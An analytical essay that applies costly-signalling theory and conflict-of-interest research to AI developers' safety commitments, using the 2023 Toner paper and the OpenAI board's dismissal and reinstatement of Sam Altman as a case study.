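# Costly signals of safety commitment by AI developers, and conflicts of interest among the insiders who criticise them

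## What makes a signal costly and what makes an interest conflicting

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are among the small number of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Leaders of all three have warned that AI could do enormous harm, and all three companies say they build it with safety in mind. Developers sometimes back such statements with actions, such as holding back a finished model, promising to stop training under certain conditions, giving outsiders a say over the board, publishing safety research or turning down a contract. Any of these may show that a company means what it says, but it may also be good business, in which case a company that cared nothing for safety would have done the same.

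Outsiders who want to know whether a developer is committed to safety depend heavily on insiders, meaning directors, employees, advisers and the people who run rival companies. Insiders know more than the public, but many of them own shares in a developer, sit on its board, work for it or have family who do. Outsiders therefore have to judge both the developer's act and the person who vouches for it or attacks it. Economists and scholars of international relations have studied when an act is evidence of an intention, under the name of costly signals. Research on conflicts of interest, mostly medical and legal, covers how far to rely on someone who has something else at stake.

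### Cheap talk

The people who run an AI developer know roughly how much profit they would give up for safety, but customers, regulators and prospective employees do not. Economists call this asymmetric information. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains it with the standard example of used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and half are bad, and buyers would pay 2,000 for a good one and 1,000 for a bad one but cannot tell them apart. They will offer at most the average, 1,500. An owner who thinks his good car is worth 1,700 keeps it, and the market fills up with bad cars. The same thing could happen with safety. If outsiders give every developer the same middling trust, a careful developer gives up profit for safety and gets nothing in return.

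A developer's announcement that it is careful does little to set it apart from a careless developer, which can announce the same thing. Such an announcement is cheap talk, a statement that costs the same, usually nothing, whether or not it is sincere. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use advanced AI against them, treat private diplomatic assurances as the textbook case. They add that such assurances are noisy evidence but still better than none, especially when officials repeat them consistently over years.

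Cheap talk works when speaker and listener want the same thing. Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, noted that signals are uncomplicated when both sides want accurate information to be shared. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives the simplest case, in which one player sees a coin land, the other has to name the face, and both win if the answer is right. Any code will do, and the players will soon settle on one. Cheap talk becomes unreliable when the speaker gains from the listener holding a particular belief whether or not it is true, as a developer does when regulators believe that the company can be left alone.

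Rosenstock also distinguishes a company from the employees who write its ethical principles, two senders that outsiders tend to conflate. The employees may be completely honest about their own intentions, but their honesty is poor evidence of what the company will do, because its conduct depends on its incentives and on who makes its decisions.

### When a cost is evidence

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that expense alone does not prove that an act is sincere. In its model, an employer cannot tell which applicants are worth 1 to it and which are worth 2. Applicants can buy education, which does not make them more productive. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer decides to pay 2 to anyone with at least a level *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

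The less productive applicants will stay out of school if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and the more productive ones will attend if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y\** lies between 1 and 2. Within that range the employer's guess is always right, even though school teaches nobody anything. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Education therefore works as a signal only if it costs the less productive group sufficiently more.

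Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, so a threshold of 1.9 gives the employer no more information than one of 1.1, but costs the productive group nearly twice as much. Likewise, demanding a bigger sacrifice from a developer doesn't always produce better evidence.

An AI developer's signal must be worth sending for a committed firm but not for an uncommitted one. This is the separating condition. For example, a firm might delay a model for six months of extra testing to gain outsiders' trust, which is worth 10 to any firm that can get it. The delay costs an uncommitted firm 14 in lost sales, and the firm sees no other benefit. A committed firm loses the same sales but also values the testing for its own sake, so its net cost is 6. Only the committed firm delays, so outsiders are right to trust it.

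Now let the delay bring in some business. Perhaps cautious corporate customers like it, or it helps with recruiting. Spence allowed for this in a footnote, where he said that any other returns to education belong in the sum. Add a return of 5 for either firm:

| | Committed firm | Uncommitted firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of outsiders' trust | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the delay | 6 | 14 |
| Gain from delaying | 4 | −4 |
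| Net cost after a commercial return of 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Gain from delaying, with the return | 9 | 1 |

Both firms delay, and the signal no longer separates them. The gap between their costs is still 8, but both costs are now below the value of trust. In this example, the commercial return has to stay under 4 for the signal to work. A rise in the value of trust can also stop the signal from working. If a reputation for safety becomes worth 15 because governments start awarding contracts based on it, the uncommitted firm will delay even at its full cost of 14, with no commercial return.

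That result assumes that outsiders keep trusting every firm that delays. Suppose instead that they realise some of these firms are uncommitted, and that partial trust is worth proportionally less, so that a firm gains 9 if outsiders are 90 per cent sure of its commitment and 5 if they are 50 per cent sure. With a commercial return of 5, the uncommitted firm has a net cost of 9 and will delay only while outsiders are at least 90 per cent sure of the firms that do. If outsiders started out less confident than that, some uncommitted firms will delay and others will not, and confidence in the firms that delay will settle at about 90 per cent. With a return of 9, this threshold falls to 50 per cent. With a return of 14, delaying has no net cost for the uncommitted firm, so outsiders should not treat a delay as evidence of commitment.

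Strategic positioning, meaning safety conduct that pays for itself through customers, recruits, investors or favourable regulation, is a matter of degree. If Anthropic or OpenAI profited from a cautious decision, the decision is weaker evidence that the firm cares about safety. It stops being evidence only if the profit would have covered the whole cost for a firm that did not care. In practice, nobody outside the firm knows these numbers, and the firm itself may have only a rough idea of them.

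In Spence's job market, applicants look for work so seldom that they have no reason to build a reputation for honesty, so only the cost of a signal can make it credible. By contrast, the leading AI developers are few and release models several times a year. Observers can compare what a company says with what it does months later, and a company that expects to need its reputation again has some reason to protect it.

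### Promises and the gain from breaking them

A delay costs a firm money immediately, while a promise costs it nothing unless it later breaks the promise. Promises therefore need to be judged differently, because a firm that follows its interests keeps a promise only while the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain.

Suppose a developer promises to stop training if its safeguards are not ready, and breaking the promise would bring a penalty of 20 through angry customers, departing staff and hostile regulators. In the year it makes the promise, its models trail the field and an ill-timed pause would mean a loss of 5, so it would keep its word. Three years later it has a large share of the market and a pause would mean a loss of 30, so it breaks the promise, although neither its intentions nor the penalty has changed. Anyone who foresaw the larger loss should have discounted the promise from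 the start. Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy, which links what the company's models can do to the safeguards it says it will apply, contained a pause commitment of this general kind between 2023 and 2026.

Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They consider the extreme case of a state that expects AI to give it lasting dominance over all others, and conclude that an aggressive state in that position would promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break its promise. Ordinary reputational damage would be too small to stop it. They also describe a type shift problem. Signalling models usually assume that the sender's character stays fixed, but governments change leaders and leaders change their minds. Companies have the same weakness, because a founder can make a sincere promise on behalf of a company that new investors or a new chief executive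 will later control.

The penalty can also fail because nobody cares to impose it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. A developer's customers might also forgive a broken promise that got them a better model sooner. But companies can write a promise into a contract or charter that a court will enforce, an option states mostly lack. A developer that leaves its promise in a policy document it can revise alone has chosen a weaker commitment than it could have made by law.

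Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model an AI race mathematically. At each step a team either follows safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or ignores them. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize, but a team that ignored the precautions may lose everything in a disaster. If careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, then for disaster risks between about 33 and 78 per cent everyone would be better off if all took care, yet competition pushes them towards carelessness. Han and colleagues then let teams pledge safety to each other, with punishment only for those who pledge and cheat. This did better than punishing all risk-taking, which also suppressed innovation where the risks were low. The model generously assumes that the other team can see the cheating and respond,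 whereas much of the relevant conduct of AI developers happens inside the company.

### Four kinds of cost

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon divided costly signals into two kinds. A government can tie its hands by making a public commitment that will be costly to break, or it can sink costs by incurring a cost upfront that it can't recover. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this division combines two separate questions: whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. The answers give four kinds of signal, Fearon's two and two more that Quek named installment costs and reducible costs.

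Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in a 2023 brief called *Decoding Intentions*. The brief included a case study of language model releases, which was more favourable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. The examples in the table follow the brief.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct changes the bill | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
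| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it backs down | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Construction of a testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later, often over years | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can offset the cost by following through | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

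Most real signals mix these types of cost. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost, and upkeep adds installments for as long as the base stands. A developer that announces a six-month delay loses six months of sales, which is a sunk cost, and also ties its hands, since it will look foolish if it releases the model after two months. The weakness of an installment signal is that the sender may stop before the installments are complete. When a developer pledges computing power to safety research over four years, outsiders have seen only the first installment, and they have to check whether the developer delivers the rest.

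Quek ran four survey experiments on 1,707 American adults to test whether people respond to these costs. Each participant read that one country had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For three of the mechanisms, a high cost made the threat more believable, but a low cost had no more effect than no cost. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. This suggests that AI companies might do well to put up money that they get back only by keeping their word. But Quek tested threats between imaginary countries on members of the public, so the finding may not carry over to a developer's promise to be careful.

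How different it is depends partly on who benefits most from trust. Trust was worth 10 to both firms in the example. Patell and Guest argue that in their setting it is worth more to the aggressor, who can gain from a later betrayal. They conclude that sunk costs fail, because an aggressive state would spend whatever a restrained one would to earn trust. Among costly signals, they prefer reducible costs such as escrow, where the sender hands over assets and recovers them by honouring the commitment. Escrow works only if the assets are worth more than the betrayal. The argument is weaker for companies, because few expect to escape their customers, courts and governments altogether. It applies most to a developer that believes it is close to a decisive lead.

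### Signals that reassure

A government that makes threats wants others to think it is more determined than it may be. A developer that talks about safety is instead trying to reassure others that its goals are compatible with theirs, so that they will leave it free to grow. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder than coercion, for reasons that apply fairly well to AI companies.

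The first has to do with who pays. A credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender; it need not cost an honest sender anything. When a government stakes its reputation on a threat that it fully intends to carry out, it never pays the penalty for backing down. Reassurance rarely comes so cheap. A state that cuts its army to calm one neighbour becomes weaker against every other neighbour, however peaceful its intentions. Likewise, a developer that delays a model out of real concern loses ground to competitors that do not. Honest senders will therefore hold back some of the time, and outsiders who see no costly signal from a developer cannot conclude that it lacks commitment. It may simply have judged that the sacrifice would hand the market to someone worse. (An uncommitted developer would give the same explanation, of course.)

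A state's aims are harder to infer from its cooperation while its power is rising. A weak state has to cooperate whatever it wants, and it has good reason to avoid alarming anyone who could stop its rise. Yoder gives the example of China's cooperation with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, which was consistent with either peaceful or hostile aims. A young AI company similarly needs the goodwill of regulators, safety-minded recruits and early customers, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of commitment to safety than the same behaviour from a company that could behave badly without much harm to itself.

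The remaining difficulty Yoder identifies is that a receiver may see a cooperative act and not know which of the sender's concerns produced it. A developer that withholds a model may be worried about misuse, short of computing power, or keen to stop competitors from copying the model, and it has a strong incentive to cite misuse. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that a signal may be unintentional.

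### How easily a sender can fake a signal

Rosenstock approaches the same problem through biology. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air, which is difficult for a slow or sick animal. The signal is hard to fake because it uses the quality it advertises. Poisonous frogs advertise with bright colours, which harmless frogs can also grow. Other signals fall between these cases. Rosenstock treats cost and difficulty of faking as two views of the same thing, since either can keep dishonest senders out. If a signal is easy to fake, adding a cost can still exclude them, as long as honest senders can bear it.

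Documents are usually easy for a developer to produce, so it is useful to ask how easily they can be faked. A system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, is fairly easy to fake in a mild way, because the company chooses the tests and can emphasise the ones that went well without saying anything false. A report from an outside evaluator with free access to the model is harder to fake, because a dangerous model would tend to get a bad report. This holds only if the evaluator has no reason to please the company.

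Signals also become less informative once investors, governments or customers begin to reward them, because companies that want the reward will find the easiest way to earn it. Rosenstock gives the example of the bounty that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed cobras. The timing of an act therefore matters. A developer that published dangerous-capability tests before anyone expected them gave better evidence than one that publishes them after every competitor does.

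### Conflicts of interest

The theory so far lets outsiders judge acts by the costs they can see. But much of what matters is hidden from them, so they rely on people who can see it. Medicine has the longest experience with this, since patients have always had to trust doctors whose income depends on the treatment they recommend.

*Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) gave what became the standard definition of a conflict of interest. It is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's health or the validity of research. *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (Institute of Medicine, 2009) described it as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence.

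Both definitions describe a situation, and a person can be in it without having done anything wrong. A director who holds shares in a competitor has a conflict of interest from the day she joins the board, even if she goes on to judge every question fairly. To say that she is biased is a further claim, about her mind, and it needs separate evidence, for instance that she judges similar cases differently depending on which company is involved. Thompson wrote rules about situations because outsiders cannot reliably discover motives, and economists look at costs for the same reason.

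Secondary interests, such as a salary or loyalty to old colleagues, are mostly legitimate. Thompson objected to them only when they gain too much weight in a professional decision. Rules concentrate on money because it is easy to count, though ambition, friendship and marriage can distort judgement just as much. The seriousness of a conflict depends on how likely it is to sway the person and how much harm would follow if it did. A few hundred dollars of stock held by a junior engineer hardly matters, but a fortune in one developer's shares does matter if its owner helps to write the rules for all developers.

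The three common remedies for a conflict of interest are disclosure, recusal and divestment. Disclosure means telling the people who rely on one's judgement about the interest. The interest remains, and they have to correct for it themselves. Recusal means stepping out of the decision that the interest affects, which protects that particular decision. It suits a director who has a stake in one supplier far better than one whose spouse runs a competitor, since competition affects nearly everything a board discusses. Divestment means getting rid of the interest, usually by selling it or giving it away. It removes a financial interest completely, though not friendships or family ties, if the owner can find a buyer. Shares in private companies often come with limits on sale.

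Disclosure is the easiest and most popular remedy for a conflict of interest, but experimental evidence shows that it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who had seen it up close. The volunteers always earned more for accurate estimates, but some advisers earned more when the volunteer guessed high. Volunteers who were told this discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the advisers, who inflated their suggestions further when the conflict was disclosed. As a result, these volunteers made worse estimates than those who did not know about the conflict.

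Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or because they feel free to do so after giving fair warning. Their experiment with a jar of coins differs greatly from a debate over AI policy, where readers can compare several advisers and check their records later. Still, it counts against the common assumption that a critic deals with the problem by opening with "I own shares in one of these companies", because readers then know which way to correct but not by how much.

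The law requires more than disclosure from company directors. A director owes the company a duty of loyalty, so she must use her position for its benefit and not for her own or anyone else's. The classic American case is *Guth v. Loft*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1939. Charles Guth, the president of the confectionery company Loft, had acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and built it up with Loft's money and staff. The court made him hand the shares over to Loft. It explained that the rule is meant to remove temptation, so it applies even without proof that the company suffered. But Delaware law lets directors do business with their own company under certain safeguards, such as approval by informed colleagues who have no stake in the deal.

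A director's duty of loyalty depends on the organisation's purpose. In an ordinary company, directors owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. A charity's directors must serve its mission. A director who publicly questions an AI product might therefore breach her duty at an ordinary company but fulfil it at a charity whose mission is safe AI. She would breach her duty at either organisation if she spoke to help a competitor.

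### An insider's criticism as a signal

Criticism from an insider is also a signal, and it meets the separating condition if only someone who believed the criticism would have made it. American courts apply similar reasoning to hearsay. They normally exclude statements made outside court, but when the speaker is unavailable to testify, they may admit a statement that went against the speaker's own financial interest, on the ground that people seldom say such things unless they believe them.

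An engineer who leaves an AI developer may hold vested equity, meaning shares or share-like units that she has earned the right to keep. If she warns the public about the company and people take her seriously, her equity may lose value. If the company has asked her to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise it, she may have to give up something of value to speak at all. An insincere critic would have little reason to accept these losses. Her equity is a conflict of interest, but it gives her a reason to stay silent, so it makes her criticism more credible and would make her praise less so. The chief executive of a competing developer has the opposite incentive, because he gains customers if the public believes the same warning, whether or not he believes it himself.

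As with the firms, what insiders give up by criticising a developer has to be weighed against what they gain. A departing employee may give up a great deal of money but gain a better job, a book contract or the admiration of people whose opinion she values. A founder who criticises his old company may hold shares in it but have a larger stake in its rival. The balance can also change over time, for instance when an employee who lost something by speaking out later joins a competitor and is paid a salary while making the same criticisms.

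A sacrifice is also evidence only that the speaker believes what she says, and people give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. Whether she is right depends on what she was in a position to see and on her arguments, which readers can assess without regard to who pays her. If a rival's chief executive points to a sentence in a published contract, readers can check it whatever his motives. His motives matter when he reports a private conversation or asks readers to accept his judgement of what a competitor intends.

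## The paper by an OpenAI director that praised Anthropic, 2023

In October 2023 *Decoding Intentions*, the brief that applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI, compared OpenAI's safety signals unfavourably with those of Anthropic, a close competitor. Helen Toner, who worked at CSET and was one of OpenAI's six directors, wrote the brief with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. In the few weeks after it was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to get her off the board, and she and three other directors dismissed him.

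OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a company. Its directors were responsible for the charity's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals people at nearly all intellectual work, benefits everyone. So Toner owed loyalty to that mission as a director, and she also owed readers an honest assessment as a researcher.

### How the brief compared the two companies

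Most of the brief is about governments. Its first two case studies cover military AI and American efforts to promote "democratic" AI, and only the third covers companies that release language models.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner began that case study with the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. They counted it as a costly signal because the testing took time and money and because OpenAI publicly admitted many ways its product could misbehave. But they thought it had largely failed to persuade a wider public that OpenAI cared about safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, but the launch set off a scramble among competitors, and Google created a fast track through its internal reviews. They thought OpenAI had probably not published comparable tests for ChatGPT because other customers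 were already using the model it ran on. They also listed complaints about copyright, the working conditions of the people who labelled OpenAI's data, and how easily users could get round the safeguards.

The paper judged Anthropic more favourably. Anthropic said it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to avoid speeding up progress in AI, and had released it once ChatGPT made that restraint pointless. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner interpreted the delay as a signal that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had apparently provoked. Their one criticism was that Anthropic had explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website, where hardly anyone noticed the explanation.

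The comparison in "Decoding Intentions" is a little uneven. The paper relies on Anthropic's own later account for Anthropic's motive, but judges OpenAI partly by how Google reacted to the launch of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not expected to matter much. Google's reaction is good evidence of the launch's effect on the industry and weaker evidence of what OpenAI intended. The paper makes a similar point, using ChatGPT as an example of an act that obscures a deliberate signal without being meant as a signal itself.

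They also seem to have mislabeled the revenue Anthropic lost by delaying Claude as an installment cost. In the brief's summary, CSET defined installment costs as commitments whose price the sender pays "in the future instead of the present". But Anthropic lost the sales during the delay and publicly explained its reasons only in March 2023, when it was releasing Claude. It had already paid the direct cost by the time outsiders could receive the signal, which makes it a sunk cost. The case study described installment costs as fixed costs that the sender cannot offset over time, but that description fits sunk costs equally well.

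Anthropic had not committed itself to any further sacrifice, although its losses from the delay may have built up month by month, or the late start may have made it lose customers for years. A company that is still making a sacrifice gives outsiders something to check next year, whereas a finished delay shows what the company was willing to give up once. Relabelling the delay doesn't reverse the comparison with OpenAI, but it makes the delay weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave later.

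### Altman's objection

In November 2023, The New York Times reported on an email in which Altman told colleagues he had reprimanded Toner for the paper. He thought it had harmed OpenAI at a time when the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating the company's use of data, and he wrote that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how the public can interpret the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI.

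The two sides agree on that much but dispute what Altman did next. In a May 2024 podcast interview, covered in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said that he lied to other directors to push her off the board. Transformer noted that this matched earlier reports in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. The New York Times, citing unnamed people, had reported that Altman told some directors that another director wanted Toner gone, and that this director denied it when they asked. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that this differed significantly from Altman's memory of the conversations. In March 2024 Altman publicly apologised for something narrower. He wrote that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the matter with more grace and care.

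Altman admits trying to deal with a director he thought harmful, but denies deceiving anyone about it. Toner has a stake in this dispute, since she was the director he wanted to remove. She also didn't take part in the conversations in question, and must have heard about them from the colleagues who compared notes.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then its chief scientist and a director, also criticised the article. Lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025 in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI, Altman and others of abandoning the charity's mission. Sutskever said he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had supported it "at least at one point". He remembered her article as praising Anthropic, and called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. His criticism counts for more than Altman's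 complaint because he had no wish to protect Altman. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

### Why one seat mattered

If removing Toner took a majority of the six directors, Altman needed four votes. He had his own and presumably that of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a director. Sutskever would have been the third, if his support was sincere. The fourth had to come from Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora, or Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A false report that one of those two had already agreed would have been useful to Altman because it would have made the matter seem nearly settled to another director, though this does not show that he made such a report.

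Altman's own position depended on the same arithmetic. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three left during the year: the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Musk's companies. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The table is based on the assumptions that dismissing Altman took a majority of all the directors in office, and that the four who eventually voted for it would have done so regardless of who else was on the board.

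| Board | Votes needed to dismiss Altman | Votes for dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Nine directors, start of 2023 | 5 | 4 |
| Six directors, November 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| Five directors, had Toner left | 3 | 3 |
| Six directors, had an ally of Altman replaced Toner | 4 | 3 |

Altman's opponents could still have removed him if Toner had left the board, but not if one of his allies had replaced her. They therefore had a reason to act quickly, whatever they thought of the paper.

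### The dismissal and the evidence behind it

The Verge Today (2026) reported that Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document on 16 November 2023. The next day OpenAI announced that the board had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave almost no details. In May 2026 Altman testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a trial that had begun the month before. He said he had told the directors that this was a terrible way to carry out their decision, and that they had answered that it was too late to stop, as Lopatto (2026) reported for The Verge.

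Sutskever, who wanted Altman dismissed, had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors at their request. It opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear.

The memo shows what the directors read before they voted, but it is weaker evidence that the charges were true. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked her stories with the other people in them. One charge was that Altman had misreported what a company lawyer thought about the safety review of a model. Sutskever never asked the lawyer, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".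 He had suggested several people the directors might talk to, but did not know whether any director had done so.

On the other hand, Sutskever repeated the central charge in court when it was plainly against his interest. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* values his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion at the time of the trial, and Musk was asking for Altman's removal and for $150 billion from OpenAI and its backer Microsoft, to go to the charity. Sutskever also believed that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He now runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, but he wrote the memo before it existed. This is good evidence that he believed what he said about Altman. The evidence that he was right still comes largely from Murati. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she told the jury in a video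 deposition that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. She too has since founded an AI company.

Toner made some of the same points in her own sworn testimony. She cited Altman's dishonesty, his resistance to the board's oversight and what she called his "manipulation" of its processes, and said that the concerns Murati and Sutskever raised had materially advanced the board's own. She also described learning late about the release of ChatGPT, which she and her co-authors would criticise a year afterwards. Reports of this part of the deposition differ slightly, though both could be true. According to the Daily Journal, the board found out through social media. According to the Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner first heard when an employee asked another director whether the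 board knew. Either way, she had a personal grievance about the launch when she helped to assess it, as well as an unusually good view of how OpenAI had handled it.

McCauley also gave a video deposition. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, reported a former director's testimony that Altman's deceptions had fostered such a culture, and Lopatto attributed almost the same words to McCauley. Musk's lawyers then put the directors' accusations to Altman. Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that he mostly asked the lawyers to point to specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. He didn't admit to them, but his answers did little to rebut them. Musk's own company competes with OpenAI, so he had a strong motive to bring out the most damaging testimony, but the witnesses were describing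 events that predated his lawsuit.

The paper was at most one of several causes of the dismissal. Toner said in the podcast that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when he moved against her, and that his behaviour then further damaged their trust in him. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Sutskever's deposition that the fight was mostly about lying and management, and that Altman's allies afterwards blamed the AI safety movement for it. That seems broadly right, and it means outsiders can learn little from the dismissal about whether OpenAI's directors would have given up profit for safety.

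### The return, and the call with Anthropic

Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, worried that the company would collapse, publicly regretted his part in the firing and supported Altman's return. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

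During those days, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would go against the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and that she put it even more directly than that. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought these were definitely not among them. Her critics have quoted the remark ever since.

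After she had left, Toner also said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She said the lawyer warned the directors that they could be in breach of their legal duties if the company fell apart. She thought this misstated their duties, because the charity's mission came first. This is one side's account of a private conversation, but her legal point doesn't depend on whether it is accurate.

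The directors were also in contact with Anthropic. Sutskever said under oath that on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He remembered a call with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei. They expressed excitement about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner was the most supportive.

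Unnamed people told the press at the time that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic about a merger. In his deposition, Sutskever said that either Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted Toner, and that he did not know which. The Marketing AI Institute went further than his testimony when it wrote that he had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger. When the deposition became public, Toner posted that his account of the contact was false. She said she was not the one who had made the call happen, and she disputed his memory that the other directors had supported a merger.

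In court in May 2026, Sutskever again confirmed that the directors had met Anthropic about a merger, according to Reuters. Toner's denial implies that there was a call, but her recollection and Sutskever's still conflict on what she supported and who arranged the call. Sutskever was recalling a chaotic weekend almost two years later, and as a large shareholder in OpenAI he had nothing to lose by describing Toner as close to Anthropic. Toner had her reputation to protect and was not under oath when she posted. Mowshowitz found her denial highly credible, though he offered no new evidence for it. Notes or messages from that weekend could settle the question, and other people on the call could say more than they have.

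### The new board's answer

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report itself. According to the summary, the old board had lost trust in Altman and had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct had not required it. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted too hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that they had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of development or its finances.

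In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that senior leaders had privately told the board of grave concerns about Altman. Toner added in her podcast interview that executives had accused him of "psychological abuse". She also said that he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* examines her claims one by one. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's account. They cited the WilmerHale review and said that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

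The review and the accusations are easier to reconcile than the tone of this exchange suggests. A board can lose trust in a chief executive because he lied to it or because it wrongly believed that he had, and it isn't clear from the published summary which happened here. Altman's six months of candour towards the new directors don't show how he treated the old ones. Taylor and Summers were not entirely detached either. They had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman, and a finding that he had deceived his directors would have been awkward for them. But Toner and McCauley had agreed to their appointment. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, and that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its quality. He and WilmerHale agree most clearly about procedure. He called the process that led to the dismissal rushed, and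 attributed this to the board's inexperience.

### Whether Toner had a conflict of interest

Toner's two roles gave her opposing conflicts of interest. When she assessed AI companies as a researcher, her seat on OpenAI's board was a secondary interest that would normally tempt her to flatter OpenAI. She criticised it, so her seat gave readers no reason to discount the criticism and perhaps a reason to believe it, though only a slight one because OpenAI's independent directors held no shares in the company. Her possible secondary interests as a director were her academic career, which benefits from interesting papers, and any attachment to Anthropic.

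OpenAI's lawyer tried to establish that Toner had such an attachment when she questioned Sutskever. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. This is a real social connection, but it did not let Toner profit from Anthropic's sales, and Sutskever knew of it only vaguely. The paper shows that Toner thought well of Anthropic, but an opinion that one company is more careful than another is a conclusion, and not in itself a secondary interest.

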